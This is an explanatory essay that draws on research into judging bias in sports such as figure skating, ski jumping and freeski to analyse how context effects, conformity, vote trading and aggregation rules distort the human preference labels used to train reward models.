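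Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, combines reference dependence with loss aversion, which means that people care more about falling below a reference point than about rising above it by the same amount. A loss-averse judge would lower the score more for a performance one point worse than expected than they would raise it for one that was one point better. Contrast and assimilation don't require this asymmetry.

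None of these sports studies tests for reference dependence in judges. Mitsuhashi and Min found a somewhat larger and more consistent effect for the rival below than for the rival above, but the skater is the one who could lose a place, not the judge. Bartling found that professional footballers were more likely to commit offences that earned a card when their team was behind the result bookmakers had expected, which is evidence of reference dependence in players.

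Subtracting from 10 isn't evidence of loss aversion either. No routine can score above 10, so there are no gains to compare with the losses. A better test would randomly give judges high or low expectations, show them the same performances, and check whether disappointment lowers marks more than pleasant surprise raises them.

### What a reward model learns from a 6 and a 4

Suppose an annotator rates responses one at a time and c is one third. A middling response worth 5 gets a 6 after a poor response worth 2, because 5 + (5 − 2)/3 = 6. The same response gets a 4 after an excellent one worth 8. A reward model fitted by regression learns the average rating. If the middling response follows each of the others equally often, the average is 5, which is correct. If it follows the poor response three-quarters of the time, the average is 5.5.

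The error is more serious when the context correlates with a feature of the responses. Suppose one middling response ends with a summary and follows a poor response, while another has no summary and follows an excellent one. If this pattern recurs throughout the data, regression can attribute a two-point difference to the summary when the order of the responses caused it.

| Response | True quality | Previous response | Rating |
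|---|---|---|---|
| Middling, with summary | 5 | Poor (2) | 6.0 |
| Middling, no summary | 5 | Excellent (8) | 4.0 |
| Fairly good, no summary | 6 | Excellent (8) | 5.3 |

Turning these ratings into pairs doesn't correct them. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset that pairs highly rated responses with lower-rated ones. If a developer did the same here, the middling response with a summary would beat the fairly good one by 6.0 to 5.3, and the Bradley–Terry model would learn from a wrong label.

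An annotator who sees both responses together does better. Whatever came before affects both scores equally, so its effect cancels in the comparison, as leniency does. The fairly good response now leads by 1.33 whether the previous item was poor or excellent. The true gap is 1, so contrast has stretched it by a third. If contrast stretches every gap by the same proportion, the order stays right, but training pushes the policy a third harder towards the higher-scoring responses.

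Direct comparison fails when the other response changes what the annotator pays attention to. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one reward, regardless of what it is compared with. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each difference in reward is 1, so A's reward must exceed C's by 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time. But annotators might compare similar answers on accuracy and very different ones on tone, so that A beats C only 60% of the time. No set of rewards fits all three results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 61% for A over B and for B over C, and 72% for A over C, and more labels of the same kind won't correct these errors.

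Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the general problem in terms of an annotator's state of mind, but the mathematics also applies to context. If the reward of response A in context s is r(A | s), the share of labels that favour A over B is the average, over the contexts in the data, of

1 / (1 + exp(r(B | s) − r(A | s)))

The reward model has to represent this average with one number per response, so if a context that favours one kind of answer is unusually common in the data, the model's scores will be biased towards that kind of answer.

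### Context effects in recent labels

There is still little direct evidence on how the previous item affects the next score. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who had scored several highly subjective texts in a row and felt that this lowered the subjectivity scores of the texts that followed. That describes a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression. The paper also cites order effects in earlier work on emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

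Suggested answers have a clearer effect on people, at least when the task is ambiguous. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an AI model's suggestions pulled online workers' labels towards the suggested answers on a deliberately ambiguous task. The paper leaves open whether experts would be less influenced. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people did a more objective task, checking tables of emissions data that an AI system had already labelled. The accuracy of the first three suggestions did not affect how they handled the next seven, so they don't seem to have formed a lasting impression of the system. They did show a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected.

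*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that AI judges also evaluate less independently when they are shown earlier scores. Developers can avoid this by leaving those scores out of the prompt.

Adding an option can also change the choice between two existing ones. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested an AI model that assigns text to categories. When the researchers added a category similar to the main wrong answer, the log-odds of the right answer over that wrong one rose by 0.10, enough to raise the right answer's share of an even choice between the two to about 52.5%. The new category had taken probability from the one it resembled. In the main dataset, the model's top choice changed for 5–6% of items with most kinds of added option, and for 15% when the added option was a clone of an existing one. An annotator who ranks four responses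 may behave similarly, but this experiment didn't test people.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often construct a preference when asked for one. They cite older experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. When they removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed in 18.6% of cases. Some of those reversals may have happened because closely divided prompts were left with fewer votes, so the figure doesn't measure context effects alone.

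Unstable preferences may still be useful. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it, and a reward model can reasonably learn that. The problem is variation that depends on something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

### Reference points on purpose

Some training methods include a reference point by design. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response. Because there is no second response for comparison, KTO compares the response's reward with a reference point. The reward is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing the response and the original system's. The reference point is the average reward over the policy's own responses. Training moves liked responses above the reference point and disliked ones below it, and its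 effect shrinks as they move further away.

Developers can give disliked responses more weight, which resembles loss aversion, but they choose the weight rather than measure it in annotators. KTO's reference point also isn't the annotator's own. Someone used to a weak chatbot may like an answer that someone used to a strong one would reject, and KTO can't account for this difference in standards.

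### Controlling the comparison

The simplest precaution is to show everyone the same few examples first. Fasold and colleagues tried this against early caution, but did not test whether it reduces the influence of the previous item. To reduce that influence, the examples should have agreed ratings and stay visible during the work. If an annotator then judges against a point halfway between a shared example worth 5 and the previous response, the middling response gets 5.5 and 4.5 instead of 6 and 4. The examples should differ in style as well as quality, or annotators may start to reward resemblance to the best one.

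Developers can also vary what comes before each response by giving each annotator a different random order. Kramer suggests a new diving order for every round, but all the judges would still see the same previous dive. Suppose the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 2 and c is one third. The previous response then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.67 points. Averaging nine annotators with different orders reduces this to 0.22, while averaging nine who saw the same order leaves it at 0.67. For direct comparisons, developers should compare each response with weaker, similar and stronger ones, so that its reward doesn't depend on one kind of comparison. AI judges can make each judgment without seeing the previous items.

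A developer who records the order in which items were scored can include the previous item in the statistical model. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) gives each rater a separate coefficient for the previous item's effect. A single coefficient for everyone could be close to zero if one annotator shows contrast and another shows assimilation.

Developers can measure the effect more cleanly than sports researchers can, because they can show the same response many times, while a dive happens only once. They can randomly assign annotators to see the same responses after either poor or excellent items. If ratings of a response have a standard deviation of one point, 200 ratings in each condition would give the difference a standard error of 0.1 points. Correlating neighbouring ratings within each annotator's batch would be easier but misleading. In batches of ten, random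 ordering alone produces a correlation of about −0.11, which looks like a contrast effect even if annotators didn't compare responses.

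## Agreement with other judges, and trading votes

Judges can also adjust their marks to fit their colleagues' marks, either because they drift towards the mark they expect from the others or because they agree on the result in advance. Their errors are then no longer independent, so averaging removes less of the noise.

### Judges who avoid standing out

Officials often assess judges by how closely their marks match those of the rest of the panel. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, argues that this gives figure skating judges a reason to avoid unusual marks even when they think those marks are right. A judge who thinks a programme deserves 5.2 but expects the others to give 5.7 might give 5.5, a tendency Lee calls outlier aversion.

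According to a later version of the study, *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), the data came from the World Championships between 2001 and 2003. Lee first followed individual judges from one skater to the next. In Braeunig's summary, judges who had just given an extreme mark then moved closer to their colleagues, as if to make up for it. A more ordinary mark usually follows an extreme one anyway, so the evidence for outlier aversion depends on judges moving closer to the panel than they normally are.

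In a second test, Lee used a rule change that made marks anonymous and found that the spread of marks depended on how officials assessed the judges. Any change in spread seems to have been small. In Zitzewitz's wider sample of 39 events from before and after the change, the within-performance standard deviation rose from 0.20 to 0.21 for technical merit and from 0.19 to 0.20 for artistic impression.

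Lee concludes that agreement may be a poor test of whether an evaluation system works. In the 2004 version, Lee estimates that agreement removes 14% or more of the information in the marks, but that figure doesn't appear in the later abstract.

Gymnastics monitors outliers more carefully. The method Heiniger and Mercier describe flags about 5% of marks. It sets each judge's threshold from that judge's own record, so a usually precise judge is flagged for a smaller error than an erratic one. A difference of 0.1 is never flagged. Heiniger and Mercier warn that a flagged mark may be an honest mistake or even the right mark. Large discrepancies lead to a video review after the competition.

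Monitoring doesn't always make judges conform. Freeski halfpipe has had an automatic alert for extreme gaps between judges' marks since the 2019/20 season, but Krumer and colleagues report that the standard deviation of judges' marks for the same performance did not shrink. This may be because the alert carries no direct penalty.

### Seeing the other judges' marks

In some sports, judges learn their colleagues' marks after each performance. Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) tested how this affects scoring in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*. They randomly divided 27 certified judges into panels of up to five and had every panel score the same 30 videos in two sets of 15. For each set separately, they varied whether judges saw the marks of the others on their panel.

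Judges who saw their colleagues' marks gave more similar marks in the first set. Those who then stopped receiving this feedback also stopped conforming. Boen and colleagues infer that the judges had been trying not to stand out, which psychologists call normative influence. If the influence were instead informational, judges who were unsure would treat their colleagues' marks as evidence about the right standard, and should keep using that standard after the feedback ends.

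A parallel experiment with 23 Flemish gymnastics judges and 30 vaults produced that second pattern. Feedback again made the marks more alike, but the similarity lasted after the feedback stopped. Open feedback produced conformity in both experiments, but the results suggest different reasons for it. The evidence for this difference comes from very few panels. If most panels had about five judges, each of the four combinations of feedback and no feedback had only one or two panels, so one unusual panel could have determined whether the effect seemed to last.

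The two kinds of influence need different remedies. Hiding marks should stop judges from conforming out of fear. Judges who are unsure of the standard need training, because if they learn it from one another, the whole panel can settle on a wrong standard. The doctoral project *Calibration and Conformity Bias in Gymnastics Judging* is testing better calibration before competitions and changes to how officials evaluate judges.

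### Two Olympic scandals

At the 1998 Winter Olympics, one figure skating judge recorded another, Yuri Balkov of Ukraine, saying how he planned to rank the competitors. Four years later, in Salt Lake City, five of the nine judges placed a Russian pair ahead of a Canadian pair whom most observers thought had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said that her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later withdrew the statement. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a duplicate gold medal, as The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts.

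The scoring rules of the time made a deal attractive, because a skater won if five of the nine judges ranked them first, even if the other four ranked them last. Le Gougne's statement is still the main evidence of the trade. Braeunig notes that analyses of the scores have found no direct evidence of misconduct by Le Gougne.

### Looking for deals in the other judges' marks

A pattern across many events might show whether judges traded votes, where a single result can't. Zitzewitz's 2006 study compared the marks that foreign judges gave the same skaters at different events. If a Polish judge gives a French skater higher marks when a French judge is on the panel, a taste for French skating can't explain the difference, because the Polish judge would have that taste at every event.

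The total effect on the panel's average comes from a regression:

score = skater's usual level + leniency of the round + b × compatriot on panel + error

Here b is the compatriot-judge effect, the total gain from having a judge from one's own country. For competitions before the 2002 scandal, when marks could still be matched to judges, Zitzewitz attributed 25–30% of this gain to the compatriot judge and 70–75% to the other judges.

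Those percentages describe the panel as a whole. The compatriot's own mark moved about three times as far as any one colleague's, but there were many more colleagues. If the compatriot on a panel of nine adds 0.3 and each of the other eight judges adds 0.1, the additions total 1.1. The compatriot contributes 27% of that total, and the average rises by 0.12. A researcher who compared marks only within the performance would find a gap of 0.2 between the compatriot and the rest, and would estimate the skater's gain as 0.2/9, or 0.02.

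Zitzewitz's later estimates are that having a compatriot on the panel raises a competitor's average mark by 14% to 18% of the within-performance standard deviation. That is about three times what the compatriot could achieve alone, since one judge with a bias of 45% of that standard deviation would raise the average of nine judges by only 5%. Braeunig's review concludes that vote trading adds little because 14% to 18% is near the low end of the estimates for national favouritism, but those estimates describe one judge's marks rather than the panel's average.

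Zitzewitz also looked for voting blocs. He tried every way of dividing the ten countries with the most skaters into two blocs, with some left unaffiliated. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other. This split resembles the alleged alliances of 2002, even though he had left the disputed pairs event out of the data.

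In his 2012 study, he checked whether skaters simply perform better when a compatriot is judging. The judges' subjective marks rose, but base values and deductions for obvious faults such as falls did not. As a further check, he tested whether skaters gained from judges who shared their initials, and they didn't.

### Do foreign judges need a deal?

Other judges might raise their marks without agreeing to trade votes. A judge who dislikes standing out, and who expects the French judge to be generous to a French skater, has a reason to be a little more generous too. So outlier aversion could produce some of what looks like vote trading, as could courtesy to a colleague. According to Braeunig, Sandberg found that dressage judges also favour riders who share a nationality with another judge on the panel, and reluctance to give an outlying score is one possible explanation.

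In the 2012 study, a compatriot on the skater's own panel raised the combined marks for execution and presentation by 0.390 points, and a compatriot judging another discipline at the same event raised them by 0.094. The second effect is harder to explain by judges wanting to agree with each other, because a pairs judge has no need to match the marks of someone judging ice dancing. The two might trade votes, however.

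The effect may also be smaller than Zitzewitz thought. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, analysed 206,983 sets of marks by individual judges from the ten seasons after the sport ended anonymous judging. They too found higher marks for skaters whose compatriots sat on the panel, but the evidence became much weaker when they controlled for signs of quality such as starting position, past placings at world championships and the choreographer. These controls matter because the method compares different events, so if skaters have a compatriot on the panel more often in their better seasons, their improvement looks like a favour from the other judges.

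Liu and Shen found firmer evidence that judges respond strategically to one another. Between 2018 and 2022, judges gave compatriots a larger bonus when more of the compatriots' close rivals had judges from their own countries on the panel. The increase was greater when those judges had been more biased in the past. Judges may cheat more when they expect others to cheat, even without a deal. Judges also marked down rivals who skated after their compatriot, but only while the compatriot could still do well.

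### Compensation in ski jumping

Ski jumping judges seemed to do the opposite. Zitzewitz (2014) explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that a jumper got a higher mark from a compatriot but slightly lower marks from the other four judges, which left the jumper no better off. For example, if the compatriot adds 0.2 and the other four each subtract 0.05, the changes cancel out. Comparing the compatriot's mark with the other judges' marks for the same jump would then overstate the bias as 0.25 instead of 0.2.

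Later data don't clearly support this. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, found no significant adjustment of this kind. Braeunig cites another study in which ski jumping judges reinforced the compatriot judge's bias, though only at events without spectators. The studies treat home advantage differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Compensation would be an unreliable remedy anyway, because it punishes a jumper whose compatriot judge is honest.

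### A panel that agrees and is wrong

High agreement can mean that judges are accurate, but once they aim for the expected consensus, it may only show that they all expected the same thing. Suppose a famous skater has a bad day and deserves 7.0, but every judge expects the others to give 8.0 and so moves 80% of the way from a private impression to 8.0.

| Judge | Private impression | Mark given |
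|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 | 7.72 |
| B | 6.8 | 7.76 |
| C | 7.0 | 7.80 |
| D | 7.2 | 7.84 |
| E | 7.4 | 7.88 |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.80 |

The gap between the highest and lowest marks falls from 0.8 to 0.16, so an official who checks agreement would think this panel was excellent. But the panel's average is wrong by 0.8, while the judges' private impressions average exactly 7.0, the correct score. If judge C had reported 7.0, that mark would have been the only correct one and the obvious outlier.

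In The Christian Science Monitor, Zitzewitz makes a similar point about promotions. A committee that ignores the extreme opinion of the one manager who has worked closely with an employee may be discarding the best information it has. Similarly, an annotator who gives an extreme score could be the only one in the pool who knows the subject.

### Filtering labels by agreement

Annotators usually work alone, but if a developer pays or retains them according to how often they match the majority, they have the same incentive as skating judges to guess what most others will choose. If most annotators prefer long answers, one who doesn't will learn to pick the long answer anyway.

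Filtering the labels afterwards creates that incentive only if annotators expect it, but it favours the majority either way. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several media, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, couldn't reach a consensus. This makes the remaining labels more reliable if disagreement comes from carelessness. But it also removes the cases that careful people dispute, so nobody finds out how a reward model handles them.

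Filtering labels by agreement improves accuracy only if the typical annotator is right. Suppose three people independently label each pair of responses, and the developer keeps only unanimous labels. If each person has an 80% chance of choosing the better response, 98% of the remaining labels are correct. But suppose one response is fluent and contains an error that each person notices only 30% of the time, and those who miss it prefer that response. All three are right in 2.7% of such cases and all three are wrong in 34.3%. The filter removes the other 63%, and 93% of the remaining labels are wrong, compared with 70% of the original labels.

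Reward models can also do the filtering. The method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares each label with the choices of two reward models, keeps it if they agree and reverses it if they don't. When people checked the results, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. With a single older reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%. The two-model filter is clearly better, but the check only measures agreement. If people and reward models are biased towards the same style, people will approve of reversals that favour it.

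Disputed labels may still be useful for training. In a controlled experiment for *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbots more engaging, three annotators judged each pair, and the developers compared reward models trained on unanimous pairs with models trained on other versions of the data. The developers concluded that data with lower agreement could still train a reward model effectively, but that tasks requiring factual precision might need stricter agreement. But the example of the fluent error suggests that unanimity helps with facts only when most annotators know them.

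*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a cultural minority using only the pairs on which the minority's labels differ from those of a general reward model. This reverses the usual filter, because pairs on which the two agree show little about what is distinctive in the minority's preferences.

Careless labels also differ from the general model's choices, so the filter keeps them too. Suppose the minority really differs from the majority on 10 pairs in 100, the general model predicts the majority's choices correctly, and annotators mislabel 5% of pairs. Of every 100 pairs, the filter keeps about 9.5 real differences and 4.5 mistakes, which raises the error rate from 5% of the original labels to 32% of those kept. Asking the same community for a second label on each retained pair would remove most of these mistakes.

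Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves, for instance when a question returns in different wording. This protects a dissenter with stable views, whom a test of agreement with others would exclude. They suggest either dropping unreliable labels or giving each label a weight in the training loss:

total loss = sum of (weight × loss for that label)

An unreliable label then gets less weight but is still used. A self-consistent annotator can still be inaccurate. For example, one who always picks the longer response will easily pass a consistency check.

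### Labels given with a suggestion in view

Some annotators see an AI model's proposed label before choosing their own. They are like judges with open feedback, except that they may all be following the same model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* showed that on ambiguous tasks, suggestions can shift workers' labels towards the suggested ones. If three annotators accept the same wrong suggestion, the dataset records three matching labels, but their agreement is almost no evidence that the suggestion was right.

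Attitudes to AI seem to affect how much people defer to it. In *Bias in the Loop*, the annotators who liked AI least were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the system's errors. More than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey, and they performed like those who liked AI more. A developer who recruits annotators without screening them should probably expect them to be more trusting of AI.

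The simplest precaution is to record an annotator's own label before showing them a suggestion or a colleague's verdict. The annotator may then revise the label, and the developer keeps both versions. The first labels show how much annotators agree when they judge independently, and the revisions show how strongly they are influenced by what they see.

### Annotators who misreport on purpose

Annotators could also give false labels to steer a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model in which each annotator has a personal reward function and wants the final policy to score well on it. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

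Annotators can exaggerate even when they can only choose between A and B, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. Suppose nine annotators slightly prefer B and choose A 47.5% of the time, while a tenth moderately prefers A and honestly chooses it 62% of the time. Together they choose A 49% of the time, so B is ahead. If the tenth picks A every time, A's share rises to 53% and A wins.

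Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single annotator can, in the worst case, make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the annotator disagrees with everyone else and claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

The paper proves that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best policy would give. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter fails when everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two options fails when both are bad. Most real groups of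 annotators disagree less than this, so the result limits what a method can guarantee but doesn't predict its usual performance.

A median can do better if we also assume, roughly, that a policy can change each feature of its answers without changing the others. Suppose five annotators want formality levels of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. The average is 5.6, and the fifth annotator can raise it to 6 by claiming to want 10. The median is 5 in both cases. The proposed method estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses a policy that does well even under the most pessimistic plausible estimates.

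This method is only approximately strategyproof, because each estimate contains error. The most an annotator can gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per person, so quadrupling the labels halves that gain. Real features are also harder to separate than the method assumes. For example, answers with more caveats are usually longer, so an annotator could exaggerate a preference for caveats to get longer answers.

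These results are theorems, and the paper's example of annotators who misreport to promote narratives they favour is hypothetical. Annotators could plausibly have this motive when the labels concern politics or a disputed research field. Someone paid to compare recipes has less reason to misreport, because they have little interest in the resulting policy and supply a tiny share of the data.

Labels alone can't distinguish a strategic annotator from a sincere one with strong views, since both may choose A every time. Liu and Shen could detect strategy in skating because judges' bias changed with how much it could affect the result. A developer could run a similar test by randomly assigning some batches to training and others to a study that trains nothing, and truthfully telling the annotators which is which. Sincere preferences should be about the same in both, while a strategic annotator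 has a reason to exaggerate only in the training batches.

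## Trimmed means, medians and random panels

How much a biased judge can change a result depends on the rule that turns the panel's marks into a score. Judged sports have mostly used the mean, the trimmed mean or, in figure skating until the 2002 scandal, a ranking by majority. People who want to limit one judge's influence further usually propose the median.

### What one judge can do under each rule

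A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. Continuing to trim from both ends leaves only the median, the middle mark.

Suppose eight judges give a dive 7.6, 7.7, 7.8, 7.9, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, and a ninth thinks it is worth 8.0. The table shows the panel's score as the ninth judge exaggerates.

| Ninth judge's mark | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
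| 8.0 (honest) | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| 8.2 | 8.02 | 8.03 | 8.1 |
| 8.5 | 8.06 | 8.06 | 8.1 |
| 10.0 | 8.22 | 8.06 | 8.1 |

Under the plain mean, the score keeps rising until the judge's mark reaches the top of the scale. Trimming limits the gain to 0.06 but doesn't eliminate it. If the ninth judge gives 10 instead of 8.0, the panel drops the 10 rather than the 8.4, and the 8.4 raises the average. A small exaggeration raises the score slightly more than it would under the plain mean, because each of the seven remaining marks has a weight of one seventh instead of one ninth.

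The median can rise by at most 0.1 here, and a judge whose honest mark was already above it can't raise it at all. Krumer and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Moulin that sincere voting is the best strategy under a median rule if each voter wants the result as close as possible to some preferred value. In the theorem, voting sincerely means reporting the result you want, which may differ from the mark you think the performance deserves. A judge who wants a compatriot to score as high as possible would therefore be voting sincerely by giving a 10.

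Skating's old rule used each judge's marks only to rank the skaters, and the skater with the best median rank won. (From 1998 the sport compared skaters two at a time, again by majority.) Suppose five judges rank skater A first and B second, while the other four rank B first and A ninth. A wins, although A's average rank is 4.6 and B's is 1.6. The four can't hurt A further by exaggerating, but if one of the five ranks B first instead, B wins. A single judge therefore either decided the winner or had no effect on who won, depending on how the others split.

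### The 2026 ice dance final

At the 2026 Winter Olympics, the French ice dancers Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 225.82 points to 224.39. According to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026), much of the anger afterwards concerned the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, who had favoured the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance, the second of two segments.

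The official sheet for that segment, the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), lists every mark without naming the judges. Judge 1's marks come to about 137.45 for the French and 129.74 for the Americans, a gap of 7.7. No other judge favoured the French by more than 4.3, so judge 1 must be Dabouis. Five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead, though one by only 0.02.

A high mark can still raise the average after trimming, as it did in the French couple's marks for composition, one of the three programme components. The judges gave two marks of 10.00, six of 9.75 and one of 9.50. After dropping one 10.00 and the 9.50, the average is 9.79. If judge 1 had given 9.75 instead of 10.00, trimming would have removed the only other 10.00 and the average would have been 9.75. Because composition counts double, the higher mark from judge 1 added 0.08 points to the couple's score.

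Judge 1 gave the two couples 24 marks in all, and only one of them, 9.50 for the Americans' presentation, lay outside the range of the other eight judges. Judge 1's lean towards the French is obvious only when the 24 marks are added up, but the scoring system trims each element separately, so trimming gave no protection in this case. Recalculating the free dance without judge 1, and trimming the other eight judges' marks as usual, moves the margin about 1.05 points towards the Americans. Under a plain mean, removing the same judge would move it by only about 0.9.

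A shift of 1.05 isn't enough to change the winner, because the Americans lost by 1.43 overall. But an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) says that they would have won gold without Dabouis's scores, and that she also favoured the French by a wide margin in the rhythm dance, the first segment. The sheet for that segment, another of the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), doesn't name the judges either. Judge 5 favoured the French most, by about 5.7 points, and so was probably Dabouis. Without judge 5 in the rhythm dance and judge 1 in the free dance, the Americans win, as the report says, by about half a point. If Dabouis was judge 1 in both segments, the French still win without her scores, by a little over 0.1.

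When couples are this close, the choice of rule matters as much as the choice of judges. The next table shows the results of several rules, using the marks from both segments.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean for each element and component (official) | French by 1.43 |
| Plain mean | French by about 1.0 |
| Median for each element and component | Americans by about 1.3 |
| Trimmed mean without the probable French judge | Americans by about 0.5 |
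| Plain mean without the most pro-French and most pro-American judge in each segment | French by about 0.6 |

The last row is a check on the one above it. Removing only the judge who most favoured the French was bound to help the Americans, and some judges favoured the Americans, by as much as 4.1 points in the free dance and 4.6 in the rhythm dance. There is a good case for excluding a judge because of nationality, which officials know before the event, but excluding one afterwards for disagreeing in one direction is much harder to defend. The old majority rule wouldn't have settled the argument, because the judges favoured the Americans five to four in the free dance and the French five to four in the rhythm dance.

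The ISU said it had "full confidence in the scores given". According to Reuters, it argued that some variation between judges is normal, that trimming reduces the effect of outliers, and that a technical panel verifies the elements. It also pointed to judges' regular training and to a committee that assesses officials. The argument from trimming is weak here, since nearly all of judge 1's marks fell within the other judges' range. We can't tell from the sheets whether Dabouis was biased or sincerely thought the French were much better, but they do show that trimming would have done little in either case.

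### Did trimming make freeski judges fairer?

Trimming might also change how judges mark. Krumer and colleagues describe two opposing incentives. A judge who wants to look impartial has a reason to stay within the range that counts. One who wants to help a compatriot still has a reason to give the highest mark, because the second-highest mark then stays in the average. They cite two laboratory experiments on dividing a budget between projects. In one, more people voted sincerely under the median than under the mean. In the other, people misreported at every level of trimming, but their misreports moved closer to what they really wanted as trimming increased.

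Freeski halfpipe offers evidence from real competitions. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run from 0 to 100, and all five marks counted. The international federation then moved to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest marks. Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympics between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. They used a regression like the one described earlier for national favouritism, and allowed each judge's leniency to vary by season.

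Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel gave for the same run. After it, the difference was 0.125 and no longer statistically significant. The effect on scores was much smaller because each judge's mark is averaged with others. In an average of five marks, an extra 0.365 points from one judge adds about 0.07 to the score.

The same pattern appears in how often the compatriot judge gave the panel's highest mark. An unbiased judge should do so 20% of the time on a panel of five and 16.7% of the time on a panel of six.

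| | Without trimming (20% expected) | With trimming (16.7% expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Men's competitions | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| Women's competitions | 27.9% | 21.2% |

The figure for women with trimming is still significantly above 16.7%, so some favouritism probably remained.

The evidence that trimming caused the fall is weaker than it looks. The estimated change is −0.240 with a standard error of 0.168, which is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.09. A bias can be significant before a change and not significant after it without having changed significantly. The results also differ a good deal between groups. In men's finals, the bias fell significantly, from 0.635 to 0.105, but in women's finals it went from 0.477 to 0.468.

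The panel also gained a judge, and a larger comparison group can shrink the measured bias even if judges behave the same. Krumer and colleagues calculate that this could reduce the estimate by at most 20%, whereas it fell by 66%. An automatic alert for discrepant marks was introduced one season after trimming, so nearly all the later data come from judges who faced both. The judges were also mostly different people. The study has 29 judges before the change, 38 after it and 55 altogether, so only 12 appear in both periods. Allowing for leniency doesn't remove this problem, because the newer judges may have favoured their compatriots less.

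Snowboard halfpipe has always trimmed its marks, so it could serve as a comparison. If favouritism fell there too over the same years, trimming would be an unlikely explanation for the fall in freeski. Another good test would be to follow the 12 judges who served under both rules, though so small a sample would give an imprecise answer.

If trimming does change behaviour, it may be partly because the discarded marks are public. Official freeski results show them struck out, so anyone can see which judges gave them. When a data-processing script drops an annotator's extreme rating, the annotator has no such reason to be careful, unless the developer reports the result back to them.

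### What trimming discards

Zitzewitz argued in the 2006 study that ski jumping and especially figure skating trim too aggressively, because heavy trimming discards information and may make vote trading easier.

If judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, dropping the highest and lowest of nine marks loses little information. The trimmed mean is about as precise as a plain mean of 8.5 marks, while the median of nine is only as precise as a plain mean of about six. The median is worth that loss of precision only if some judges' errors are much larger than a normal distribution would predict.

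The argument about vote trading depends on how many judges take part. Suppose all nine judges think a performance is worth 8.0, but some of them agree to give it 9.0.

| Judges in the deal | Rise in mean | Rise in trimmed mean | Rise in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

On a nine-judge panel, the median gives complete protection against four colluding judges and none against five, so someone organising a deal has to recruit five but gains nothing by recruiting more. Zitzewitz notes that the median rank protects well against a minority of judges but may encourage manipulation by a majority. In 2002 the Russian pair had exactly five of the nine judges. Under the mean, each extra colluding judge adds the same amount, and the honest judges' scores still affect the result. If five judges put a skater 0.1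 ahead and the other four put the skater 0.5 behind, the skater wins by majority but loses on average by 0.17.

This argument is about skating's old majority rule, and is much weaker against dropping the highest and lowest marks. In the table, the trimmed mean stays close to the plain mean once several judges collude. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski found no sign of vote trading in ski jumping and, according to the University of Tübingen's *German magazine features new study on professional ski jumping*, concluded that trimming makes the competition fairer. The two positions are compatible, because a light trim limits the damage if each country has one biased judge and no deals exist, but does very little if judges act together.

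### Drawing judges at random

After the 2002 scandal, the ISU enlarged panels at major championships from nine judges to fourteen, then cut them to twelve when it introduced the new scoring code. A computer randomly excluded some of the judges before the usual trimming. With twelve judges, it excluded three, and the score was the trimmed mean of the other nine. The ISU argued that fixing a result with certainty would then take a larger coalition.

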